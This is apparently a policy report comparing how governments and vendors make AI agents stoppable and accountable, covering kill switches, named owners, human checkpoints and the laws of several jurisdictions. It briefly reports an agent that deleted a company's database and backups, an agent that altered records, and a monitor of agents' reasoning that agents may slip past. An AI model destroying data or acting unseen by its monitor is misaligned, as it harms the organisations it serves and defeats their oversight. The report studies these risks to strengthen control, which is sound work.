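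A department that deploys an agent in its own systems should have an easier task, because it knows which agent to watch and can keep the agent's logs. It may still miss harm that the agent causes elsewhere. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends a "control tower" that gives staff a central view of the agents and may automate incident response, but it can act only on the information it receives. The first person to notice a problem may work for another organisation, so departments should also give outsiders a way to report an agent's behaviour to someone who can pause it.

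### Who may stop an agent, and how quickly

None of the four guides fully specifies who should have the authority to stop an agent. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) says "authorised personnel" can pause or stop a system if risks emerge, but leaves agencies to choose them. In the Government of Canada's ticket example, employees have a one-click stop button. Canada's rule on pausing an agent whose ownership is unclear implies that someone besides the owner must be able to pause it.

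People may not press a stop button even when everyone has access to one. Perez describes how a man fell and got caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. Passengers went by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Employees who work with an agent therefore need to know that stopping it is part of their job, and that nobody will blame them for a good-faith false alarm.

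A sensible arrangement lets any of these employees pause the agent but allows only the owner or the owner's delegate to restart it. An unnecessary pause usually loses some time, while an unwise restart may repeat the original damage. The pause itself also has to be safe, or an employee could interrupt a payment batch and create the duplicates described above.

The guides don't set a time limit either. OpenAI adopted one after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An AI monitor reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims to automate shutdown entirely for severe problems.

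Pausing by default is a good rule, because staff who can't decide don't have to justify stopping the agent. But in 30 minutes, the faulty agent that altered 30 records a minute would alter another 900. A department can work backwards from the damage it could tolerate. If it could accept 60 wrong records, it would have two minutes to notice the problem and stop the agent, which is probably too short for a person. It could automate the pause, or limit the agent to two records a minute and keep the 30-minute response. Even with a faster response, OpenAI's monitor could miss problems, because an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what it is doing.

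The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to test their incident response plans regularly, but don't say how often. Organisations could reasonably rehearse a stop before launch and again after any change to the agent's tools or connected systems. In a copy of the live system, staff could start a batch, press the stop button halfway through and look for anything still running ten minutes later. This would reveal sub-agents and queued letters, which a test that only checked whether the main program had ended would miss. Staff should also practise the restart, because duplicate payments would occur at that point.

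### Stopping an agent on a vendor's servers

A customer usually can't end a process that runs on a vendor's servers, but it can revoke the agent's access to its own systems, block the connection or disable the agent's accounts. These measures protect the customer's records, but the agent may keep working on data the vendor already holds or sending messages through the vendor's own mail service. IMDA advises asking for separate identities and narrow access keys. With these, the customer can cut off one agent without disconnecting the whole product.

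Public information about vendors' stop controls is poor. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and looked for emergency stops, among other features. According to a ZDNET report excerpted in beSpacific's *MIT – AI agents are fast, loose and out of control*, they found "no documented way to shut down a rogue bot" for many systems. For many enterprise agents, it was also unclear whether customers could monitor each run in detail.

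Customers can't plan to use a stop control that the vendor hasn't described, but missing documentation doesn't prove that a product lacks one. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and some correspondence with developers, and did not test the products experimentally. They distinguish features they found no information about from features they confirmed were absent. Companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries, and some products may have changed since.

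Browser agents are a particular concern because, according to the AI Agent Index's website, they allow limited intervention during a task. The website places them at the two highest of five levels of autonomy, where the user mainly approves or observes. A customer may be able to close the browser window, but should find out whether that ends the task or only hides it.

Some wider evidence also suggests that technical controls are lacking. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent of these, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible with an agentic system, people mostly lacked the technical means, not the legal authority. The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems, because systems stopped before they do harm are less likely to appear in a collection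 of harmful incidents.

Vendors can also stop an agent that the customer wants to keep running. A customer that had built an agent on Fable 5 would have lost its model on 12 June through no fault of its own. Few customers can have depended on it heavily, since it had been public for only three days, but the withdrawal of an older model could interrupt many services at once. Customers with important services should keep a second model they have already tested, or a manual process that staff still know how to run.

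Before buying an agent, a customer should ask the vendor to demonstrate stopping it during a realistic task. The contract can then state how quickly the vendor must respond to a stop request, whether the stop covers sub-agents and queued work, and which logs the customer will receive. It should also require the vendor to report incidents promptly, so the customer doesn't wait as long to hear about them as Services Australia did.

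## Which requirements are legally binding in Canada, Australia, Singapore and the European Union

A contract can require a vendor to stop an agent when its customer asks. Whether the customer must have a pause mechanism, a named owner or human checkpoints depends on the country and on what the agent does.

An organisation can ignore official advice without breaking a rule, although a court might treat the advice as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. An internal government rule binds officials because their superiors can enforce it, but it usually gives the public no grounds to sue. Regulators and courts enforce legislation against everyone it covers. Canada's guide on agents and Singapore's framework are advice, while Canada's directive on automated decisions is an internal rule. The Australian addendum is worded like a rule, but its introduction calls it guidance. The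 European Union (EU) has a general statute on AI, but the parts most relevant here do not apply until December 2027.

### When Canada's directive applies

The Government of Canada tells departments considering an agent to check whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies. The directive is mandatory and dates from 2019. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, an amendment of 24 June 2025 strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring.

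The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out five conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- a federal department uses it, which covers about 97 institutions;
- the department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since;
- it plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests;
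- it replaces or assists human judgment;
- it is in production, which includes any pilot that affects real clients.

The first condition excludes some important bodies. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the Canada Child Benefit, is exempt because of its founding statute.

Under the third and fourth conditions, a system can be in scope even if it only reads and drafts and an officer makes the final decision. The directive applies even if the system only summarises a client's information for the officer who decides on eligibility. A department could therefore follow the advice on agents, with read-only access and a person making every decision, and still have to comply with the directive.

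Purely clerical work is exempt, such as checking that an applicant has filled in all the mandatory fields. The directive therefore probably doesn't apply to the agent that checks grant applications for completeness if it only detects missing documents. It does apply if the agent judges whether an employer's letter is good enough proof of income, because the agent is then assisting human judgment. Tests on sample data are also exempt, but a first stage of 500 live applications is not.

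### Impact levels and the final decision

A department subject to the directive must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated on 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The score as a percentage of 169 sets the impact level, which determines many of the department's duties.

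| Level | Score | Expected impact | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | 0–25% | Little or none | The system may make it |
| **II** | 26–50% | Moderate | The system may make it |
| **III** | 51–75% | High | A person must make it |
| **IV** | 76–100% | Very high | A person must make it |

The rule on final decisions is in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the proposal that preceded the 2025 amendment, kept the rule. It would also have required people to review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness at the two higher levels, and to take part in quality assurance and be able to override decisions at the two lower levels. Both versions require a department's deputy head, its most senior official, to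 approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, to approve a Level IV system.

Good safeguards can change the level. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. Suppose an agent scores 90 risk points:

90 ÷ 169 = 53%, which is Level III

With 62 or more mitigation points, the department recalculates:

(90 × 0.85) ÷ 169 = 45%, which is Level II

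The deduction can remove the requirement that a person make the final decision for any agent with a risk score between 51 and about 58 per cent. Departments earn the deduction by consulting people and planning well, but the decisions still matter just as much to applicants.

The tool also tells staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing the answer to a risk question lowers the score. That is a poor rule for agents, because a department may not know how an agent will behave until staff have watched it for some time. A cautious department would respond to an unknown answer by running more tests before relying on the result.

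At Level II, the directive is less strict than the advice on agents, under which a person would still review most approvals and payments. A department could therefore comply with the binding directive without following the advice.

The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance. The 2023 version allowed the Treasury Board to respond to a breach with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. An applicant who believes a department has treated them unfairly would normally rely on administrative law, which requires a fair procedure whether or not the department used an agent.

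### What "must" means in Australia

The Australian Government divides the addendum's criteria into those that agencies "must" meet and those they "should" meet. Agencies must assign accountability to a person, maintain human oversight and explain how the system reaches decisions. They should set up an orchestration layer and manage the agent's memory. An agency can claim to follow the standard without meeting every "should" criterion, as long as it meets all the "must" criteria.

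The "must" criteria are not law. The DTA describes the whole text as "best-practice guidance" in the introduction. The addendum applies to "agencies" without listing them, and sets no deadline, reporting duty, audit or penalty. An agency that named nobody as accountable for its agent would fail to meet the standard, but the addendum includes no way to detect this.

The DTA's separate policy on the responsible use of AI in government applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are broadly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. Agencies also remain subject to privacy, records and administrative law.

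An agency can give the addendum more force by writing its criteria into contracts. If a contract requires a supplier to meet the criterion on fail-safes, a supplier whose product has no kill switch is in breach. The agency would first have to write the missing technical requirements, because a court could do little to enforce a clause that only repeated the criterion.

### Liability under a voluntary framework in Singapore

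Singapore's framework is voluntary for every organisation that deploys agents there. But as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) points out, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. That accountability comes from ordinary contract, negligence and data protection law.

*Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, shows how ordinary contract law can deal with automated actions. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's software sold one currency at about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, arguing that they rested on a mistake. The court held that the contracts were binding and that Quoine had broken them. No person had agreed to the individual trades, so the majority looked at what the programmer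 had known and believed when writing the software.

The majority relied on the fact that the programs were deterministic and did only what their programmers had told them to do. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same input, and the people who configured it may have had no particular transaction in mind. So it is uncertain whose knowledge would count if an agent agreed to an absurd price, and a deployer cannot assume that it could escape the contract.

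Some organisations face firmer expectations from their own regulators. Conventus Law mentions proposed guidelines on AI risk, including the use of agents, for financial institutions such as Bank of Singapore. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act binds private organisations but not public agencies, which follow separate rules.

### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to public benefits, or part of products that already need safety approval under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

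The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts its own name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds an agent for its own use is both. The main duties divide as follows:

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk management** (Article 9) | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test it against measures set in advance | Report problems that the provider needs to know about |
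| **Human oversight** (Articles 14 and 26) | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support they need |
| **Operation** (Article 26) | Supply instructions for use | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk |
| **Logs** (Articles 12 and 26) | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

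Article 9 covers the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider of a benefits agent, for example, would almost certainly have to consider that busy officers might approve recommendations without reading them. Providers must also consider what they learn after the system goes on sale. They must reduce risks to an acceptable level, but don't have to eliminate every one.

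Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to recognise the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A button that stopped a payment batch but left records that didn't match the bank's would not meet that standard. Unlike Canada's guide, the article does not specify that the stop must work independently of the agent, but a provider would struggle to argue that people can stop a system effectively if the agent can ignore the button.

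Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have "authority", which gives them some protection against being blamed for failures they had no power to prevent. If an official monitoring an agent cannot halt it because the director who must give permission is on leave, the deployer has probably failed in its duty. Deployers must also provide "support", which is a reason to staff the role properly, although the Act sets no number of reviewers or minimum time for each case.

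Under Article 26, deployers must also stop using a system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. Deployers must keep logs for a minimum of only six months, so an applicant who challenges a refusal after that may find the records gone unless another law required the agency to keep them.

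Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined and by how much.

### The dates after the July 2026 amendment

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. A few days before that deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing the technical standards that providers would use to comply, and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessments.

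*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Until then, a deployer doesn't have to assign overseers or keep logs under Article 26, though it may have similar duties under other laws.

The postponement covers only part of the Act, and the general application date stayed the same, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies to all deployers, whatever their agents do. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. A short course could satisfy the new wording even if many staff learned little from it.

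### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rödl & Partner's *France* (2025) describes such processing as prohibited by default. It is lawful only if the person has explicitly consented, a contract makes it necessary, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

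Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on the word "solely". According to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA adopts final ADMT regulations as Netherlands issues human intervention guidance*, European data protection authorities accept that the article does not apply when a person reviews the recommendation and considers other factors. The review must be meaningful, and an official who approves each recommendation within four seconds would almost certainly fail that test.

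In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A German credit agency had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court's reasoning could also apply to an agent that only makes recommendations, if officials nearly always follow them.

### A benefit-screening agent in all four systems

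Suppose a public office pays a heating allowance to people on low incomes. An agent reads each application, retrieves tax and residence records, compares them with the eligibility rules and recommends approval or refusal to an officer, who makes the decision. The office is considering letting the agent decide the clearest cases by itself.

| Place | Main text for this agent | Does it bind the office? | Must a person make the final decision? |
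|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada** | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes, as an internal rule | At Levels III and IV |
| **Australia** | Agentic addendum | It says "must", but nobody checks compliance under it | No, a person may only watch and intervene |
| **Singapore** | IMDA's framework | No | It is recommended for high-stakes decisions |
| **EU, now** | GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, as law | Yes, unless an exception applies |
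| **EU, from 2 December 2027** | AI Act, in addition to the GDPR | Yes, as law | Not under the AI Act, but people must be able to oversee and override the system |

In Canada, the directive applies even if the officer decides every case, because the government's examples of systems in scope include those that recommend approving or denying a benefit. The office would have to publish its impact assessment and tell applicants how to challenge a decision. Under the 2024 proposal, for every refusal at Level II or above, the office would also have to explain the main factors behind the decision and how officers used the system's output. The agent's written reasoning would be too unreliable to serve as the basis for that explanation.

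In Australia, the office could let the agent decide the clearest cases under the addendum if the office named an accountable person, maintained oversight and could explain the decisions. The DTA gives human-on-the-loop as an example of suitable oversight. That may not be enough to protect an applicant who is wrongly refused. An official who notices the error two days later can reverse the decision, but the applicant may have gone without heating in the meantime.

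In Singapore, IMDA would advise a human checkpoint for a high-stakes decision, but the office could lawfully ignore this advice. If the office refused someone because the agent had read the wrong tax record, the refusal would still be the office's decision, and the person could use whatever appeal or court review Singapore's law provides.

In the EU, Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance. A heating allowance for poor households very probably counts as such assistance. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never those that profile people. Profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's economic situation, so an agent that assesses incomes would probably not be exempt, though one that only sorts scanned documents by type might be.

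If the office bought the agent, the vendor would be responsible for risk management and the stop control, and the office would be responsible for the people who oversee the agent. The office would also have to tell applicants that it uses the system and assess the system's effect on their fundamental rights before first using it. If the office built the agent itself, it would have both sets of duties.

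Until December 2027, Article 22 of the GDPR is the more immediate constraint. The office could let the agent refuse applications by itself only if a law authorised this and provided safeguards. Approvals are less contentious but also have legal effects, so the office should have a legal basis for automating them too.

A benefit office that can't explain its system faces legal risk beyond Article 22. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* cites SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, as a case where poor traceability made errors hard to find and correct. In 2020, a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was not transparent enough.

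The July 2026 amendment (the Omnibus) may help the office detect discrimination. To check whether its agent wrongly refuses disabled applicants more often than others, the office needs data on disability, which the GDPR tightly restricts. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers, such as the office, where strictly necessary.

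### General office work outside the high-risk list

Most of the agents described so far do office work, such as sorting email, booking meetings, paying suppliers, closing IT tickets or writing code. None of this is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so even after December 2027 the Act will not require a stop button, a trained overseer or six months of logs for such an agent. A European company could deploy an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database and its backups without breaking Articles 9, 14 or 26.

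Some duties would still apply. The company must take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI. If the agent deals directly with outsiders, the provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The GDPR requires the company to secure any personal data the agent can reach and to use no more of it than necessary, which is in effect a legal duty to apply something like least privilege. The company could also be liable for breach of contract or negligence, as Air Canada was for its chatbot.

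In Canada, too, an agent for general office work usually falls outside the directive. The government's examples of exempt systems include email filters and tools for drafting documents. Canada's guide on agents still applies to such work as advice, as Singapore's framework does in Singapore. The Australian addendum covers any agency that uses agentic AI, however minor the task. The non-binding texts therefore cover far more agents than the binding ones. Of the texts discussed here, only the non-binding ones recommend a kill switch for an agent that only pays invoices.

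An office agent may also start doing high-risk work without any change to its software. Suppose a council buys one to manage documents and calendars, and a manager then asks it to read 80 applications for a heating allowance and list the people who seem ineligible. The agent is now evaluating eligibility for a public benefit.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The council could then be responsible for risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for an agent whose model it can't inspect. It is uncertain whether one manager's request would change the intended purpose, but regularly using the agent this way probably would.

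### Does the AI Act fit agents?

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This works well for software that scores loan applications. But the provider of a general agent may describe its purpose only as helping with office work and leave users to choose the tasks. It can't analyse the risks of every task, and it can't tell from a list of sensitive uses which ones its customers will choose.

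The Act is also hard to apply to agents that change after launch. It requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system in a way the original assessment did not foresee. A deployer may connect an agent to a new tool in minutes, and the connection could change what the agent can do more than a new version of the software would. Deployers could hardly use these agents if every such connection counted as a substantial modification, but if none did, the assessment would soon be out of date.

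Defenders of the Act can reply that its drafters anticipated autonomy. The definition of an AI system refers to varying levels of autonomy and to outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. Human oversight must be proportionate to a system's autonomy and risks. The Act also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the criteria for identifying these models include their autonomy and the tools they can access. *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), from the policy organisation The Future Society, argues along these lines and concludes that the Act applies to agents although its drafters did not have them in mind.

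The Act's reliance on purpose also benefits the people affected. A household that loses its heating allowance suffers the same harm whether a simple scoring program or an elaborate agent caused the loss, and the Act covers both. A law based on the technology would need to define an agent, and the four governments' guides do not share a definition.

These replies are convincing for an agent that a vendor sells for benefits or recruitment. They are weaker for a general agent, because the provider can prohibit high-risk uses in its terms. The duties then fall on a customer who ignores those terms, usually the party least able to fulfil the duties. Advertising counts towards the intended purpose, so a vendor that promotes its agent to recruiters can't rely on such terms, though one that promotes it for "productivity" probably can.

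The Omnibus relies even more explicitly on the provider's intention when it defines safety components, the parts of a product that make it high-risk. According to the preamble, a system performs a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. Systems intended solely for convenience, automation or assistance to users do not qualify. An agent sold to help a hospital save electricity might therefore fall outside the category even if it could switch off the ventilation by mistake. The narrower definition exempts many harmless products from heavy regulation, but it takes little account of what an agent has permission to do.

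The European Commission issued draft guidelines on transparency and on which systems are high-risk at about the time the Digital Omnibus became final, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum lists forthcoming guidelines on risk management and quality management. These concern provisions for companies that must also follow similar procedures under other EU laws, so they will probably help a medical device manufacturer more than a council using an agent for office work.

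A deployer can resolve the difficulty in its own case without waiting for the Commission. If the council's office agent can't access applicants' files, the manager can't use it to screen applicants. A staff handbook rule against high-risk uses would be easier to write, but an employee with a backlog and a capable agent has a strong reason to ignore it.

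## Requirements in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Japan and South Korea

A council using the same office agent outside the EU would face quite different rules. The United States has a binding memorandum on AI in federal agencies, and South Korea has a statute covering businesses that offer AI products. China has a policy specifically on agents, though it is not legislation. Japan's advice is voluntary and has covered agents since March 2026. The UK government advises its own departments on AI and relies largely on data protection law for binding rules. The cyber security agencies of the United States and the UK also co-signed the joint guide, which gives security advice.

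### M-25-21 and high-impact AI in US agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets management policy for the executive branch. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), directs agencies to adopt AI faster and sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. The memorandum binds federal agencies, including independent regulators, but gives the public no rights. It does not apply to AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards.

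None of the safeguards is specific to agents, but they cover agents because Vought's definition of AI includes fully autonomous systems and systems that run without human oversight. The definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it leaves out much of the older automation that Canada's definition of an agent would include.

A use of AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, safety or access to critical government services. Because actions count as well as decisions, an agent that stops a benefit payment can qualify even if nobody thinks of this as a decision. A use is still high-impact if a human oversees it, so an office with a benefit-screening agent could not avoid the safeguards just by having an officer sign each refusal.

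The words "principal basis" leave out some agents that Canada's directive would cover. If an agent summarises a file and the officer reads the file too, the summary is probably not the principal basis for the decision. It may become the principal basis if busy officers stop reading the files, even though nobody has changed the software. Vought counts a change in the context of use as a "significant modification" if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. Agencies have to plan for reassessment after such changes, but someone first has to notice that officers have stopped reading the files.

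Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment. An agency reviewer who was not involved in the development comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it and train its operators. Where appropriate, it must also give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

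If an agency has no access to a vendor's code, model or data, it must test the product another way, such as by sending it queries and examining the outputs. To test an agent, the agency would also need a log of tool calls, because an agent can take a wrong step and still produce a correct output.

The signature identifies who accepted the risk. Vought wants agencies to let trained officials at the lowest appropriate level accept it, preferably officials accountable for the program's results. In Canada, the most senior official in a department must approve a Level III system. A program manager usually knows the work better and can act faster, but a junior official who signs under pressure could become the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes. The independent review offers some protection, because the signatory receives the reviewer's comments and the agency keeps them with the assessment.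 The memorandum has no equivalent of Canada's rule on what happens to an agent when its owner leaves.

The rules on human checkpoints and stopping a system are brief. Oversight must be "suitable for high-impact use cases", which lets each agency decide whether a person approves actions in advance. Agencies must also provide a fail-safe against significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that has never had a stop control could argue that adding one would be inconsistent with its practices. Vought gives a much narrower example of impracticability, in which a safety mechanism must act immediately to prevent harm and cannot wait for a person's approval.

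Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. Ending a non-compliant use could take weeks, so an agency also needs a way to pause a malfunctioning agent within minutes. The safeguards do not limit an agent's tools or permissions, or require agencies to be able to undo its actions.

An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and the agency has to publish a summary of each waiver. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should let people opt out of a pilot when possible and still apply the safeguards where practicable. The grant agent's first stage of 500 live applications might therefore be exempt in the United States, but Canada's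 directive covers any pilot that affects real clients.

### NIST's work on standards for agents

The US government is looking to technical standards for rules specific to agents. In February 2026, a centre within NIST launched a program to make agents secure, able to work together and widely trusted, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

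NIST began by asking for information. The law firm Pillsbury lists March and April 2026 deadlines for comments on agent security and on a concept paper about identity. NIST's ten principles for managing agents' identities fit the third line of work, which still seems to be at an early stage.

NIST's standards are normally voluntary, but Pillsbury expects they may later influence procurement requirements and the supervision of financial institutions. For example, if an agency's contract required every agent to have its own verifiable identity, a vendor whose agents shared one account would be in breach. The agency would still have to decide which actions need a person's approval.

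### Advice and data protection law in the United Kingdom

The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, gives the public sector non-binding advice on AI in general. It asks organisations to maintain meaningful human control, including by having people validate high-risk decisions, and to test AI systems before release and check them regularly afterwards.

The National Cyber Security Centre's advice on prompt injection applies more directly to agents. In December 2025, the Centre warned that developers may never be able to prevent these attacks completely, and advised them to limit the damage a successful attack can do. It suggested that a task may not suit a language model if the remaining risk is too high.

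The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The report covers future developments and is not formal guidance, but the regulator says organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. One of its concerns is that deployers will define an agent's purpose too broadly so that it can take on open-ended tasks. A purpose such as "helping with office work" would make it hard to show that the agent needs any particular file.

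UK law on automated decisions has been looser than the EU's since February 2026, when changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations may now let software make significant decisions alone if they tell the people affected and let them object, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The benefit office could let its agent refuse some applications without an officer's approval, but would have less freedom if the agent relied on information about disability.

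Data protection law requires organisations, where appropriate, to be able to restore personal data after an incident. A company that lost personal data and its backups the way PocketOS lost its database could have trouble showing that it had met this duty. The law does not require a kill switch or a named owner for each agent.

### China's policy on agents

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the country's economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued a policy on AI agents. Its title translates roughly as *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents*. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the three bodies want agents to grow in an orderly way as part of "AI plus", the government's campaign to spread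 AI through the economy.

According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the framework is the first in which China systematically treats agents as a separate subject of governance. Earlier rules concentrated on generative AI, model registration, content moderation and data. Content rules are of limited use for agents, because an agent can cause harm, such as deleting a database, without producing any prohibited content.

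The Opinions are not legislation. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as "high-level opinions" that prepare for a dedicated framework. Chinese authorities generally use such documents to set a direction for officials and industry, then add detailed duties and penalties through regulations or standards. PolicyCN reports that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, so binding rules may well follow.

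National security also affects who may own the companies that make agents. Just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, Chinese authorities blocked a foreign acquisition of Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. PolicyCN takes this as a sign that the government considers agents strategically sensitive. The possibility of a forced change of ownership gives customers of such vendors another reason to have a tested alternative.

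For now, China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives deployers more definite duties. Anyone significantly affected by an automated decision may demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Organisations must assess the impact before they use personal information for automated decisions, and keep the assessment for at least three years. They must also set reasonable permissions for handling personal information and prepare plans for security incidents.

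Deployers can apply these duties to agents, but the law requires less than the guides recommend. It does not require a switch that stops the agent, and it is little help when an agent harms a business without using personal information, for example by ordering far too much stock.

### Japan's voluntary guidelines

Japan's main text is *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2*, published on 31 March 2026 by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. It is non-binding "soft law" for businesses and public bodies that develop, provide or use AI. The ministries chose this form because legislation may lag behind the technology and detailed duties might inhibit innovation. They also expect reputation to have some effect, because a business may lose opportunities if the public considers its efforts inadequate.

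The new version defines an AI agent as an AI system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. In a footnote, the ministries use "agentic AI" only for systems with several agents, as the glossary of Canada's guide does.

The ministries explain the additions in their slides on the year's changes to the guidelines, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026). Their advisers wanted the guidelines to state risks and precautions explicitly because agents and "physical AI", such as robots, were spreading and causing more problems. They also warned that the guidelines were getting longer and had to be usable by small businesses and local governments new to the subject.

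Most of the specific advice on agents is in the appendices. According to the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), from a Japanese law firm, the ministries warn that agents and physical AI may take unintended actions, give attackers more ways in and be hard to control because they are complex. They advise businesses to build in mechanisms for human judgment, apply least privilege and consider what data remains in the hardware. For instance, a company selling an old delivery robot should check that the robot no longer holds recordings of customers' homes.

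The general advice applies to agents too. In their summary, *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), the ministries ask businesses to consider timely human intervention instead of letting AI make decisions alone. When a business uses AI output to help evaluate a particular person, people should make a reasonable judgment of their own. To counter automation bias, the guidelines suggest that anyone who approves an AI system's judgment should work out the reasons for approval independently. Checkpoint staffing would have to allow for the time this takes.

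The guidelines come with a worksheet for planning specific measures. In *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026), the ministries tell businesses to decide who will be responsible for carrying it out and to set a date for review. That person need not own any particular agent, so a business with 20 agents could follow this advice without making someone accountable for each one. The two outlines call for prompt action on incidents but mention neither an external pause mechanism nor a way to undo an agent's actions.

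Japanese ministries have additional guidance for their own systems. Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* reports that the government approved an update in June 2026 with stronger risk management requirements. The update covers high-risk uses and the role of chief AI officers, and would presumably apply to an agent built on generative AI.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

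South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has no separate rules for agents, but its definition of an AI system includes systems with varying levels of autonomy. The Act places extra duties on businesses that offer "high-impact" AI in listed fields, such as healthcare, hiring, lending and eligibility for public services.

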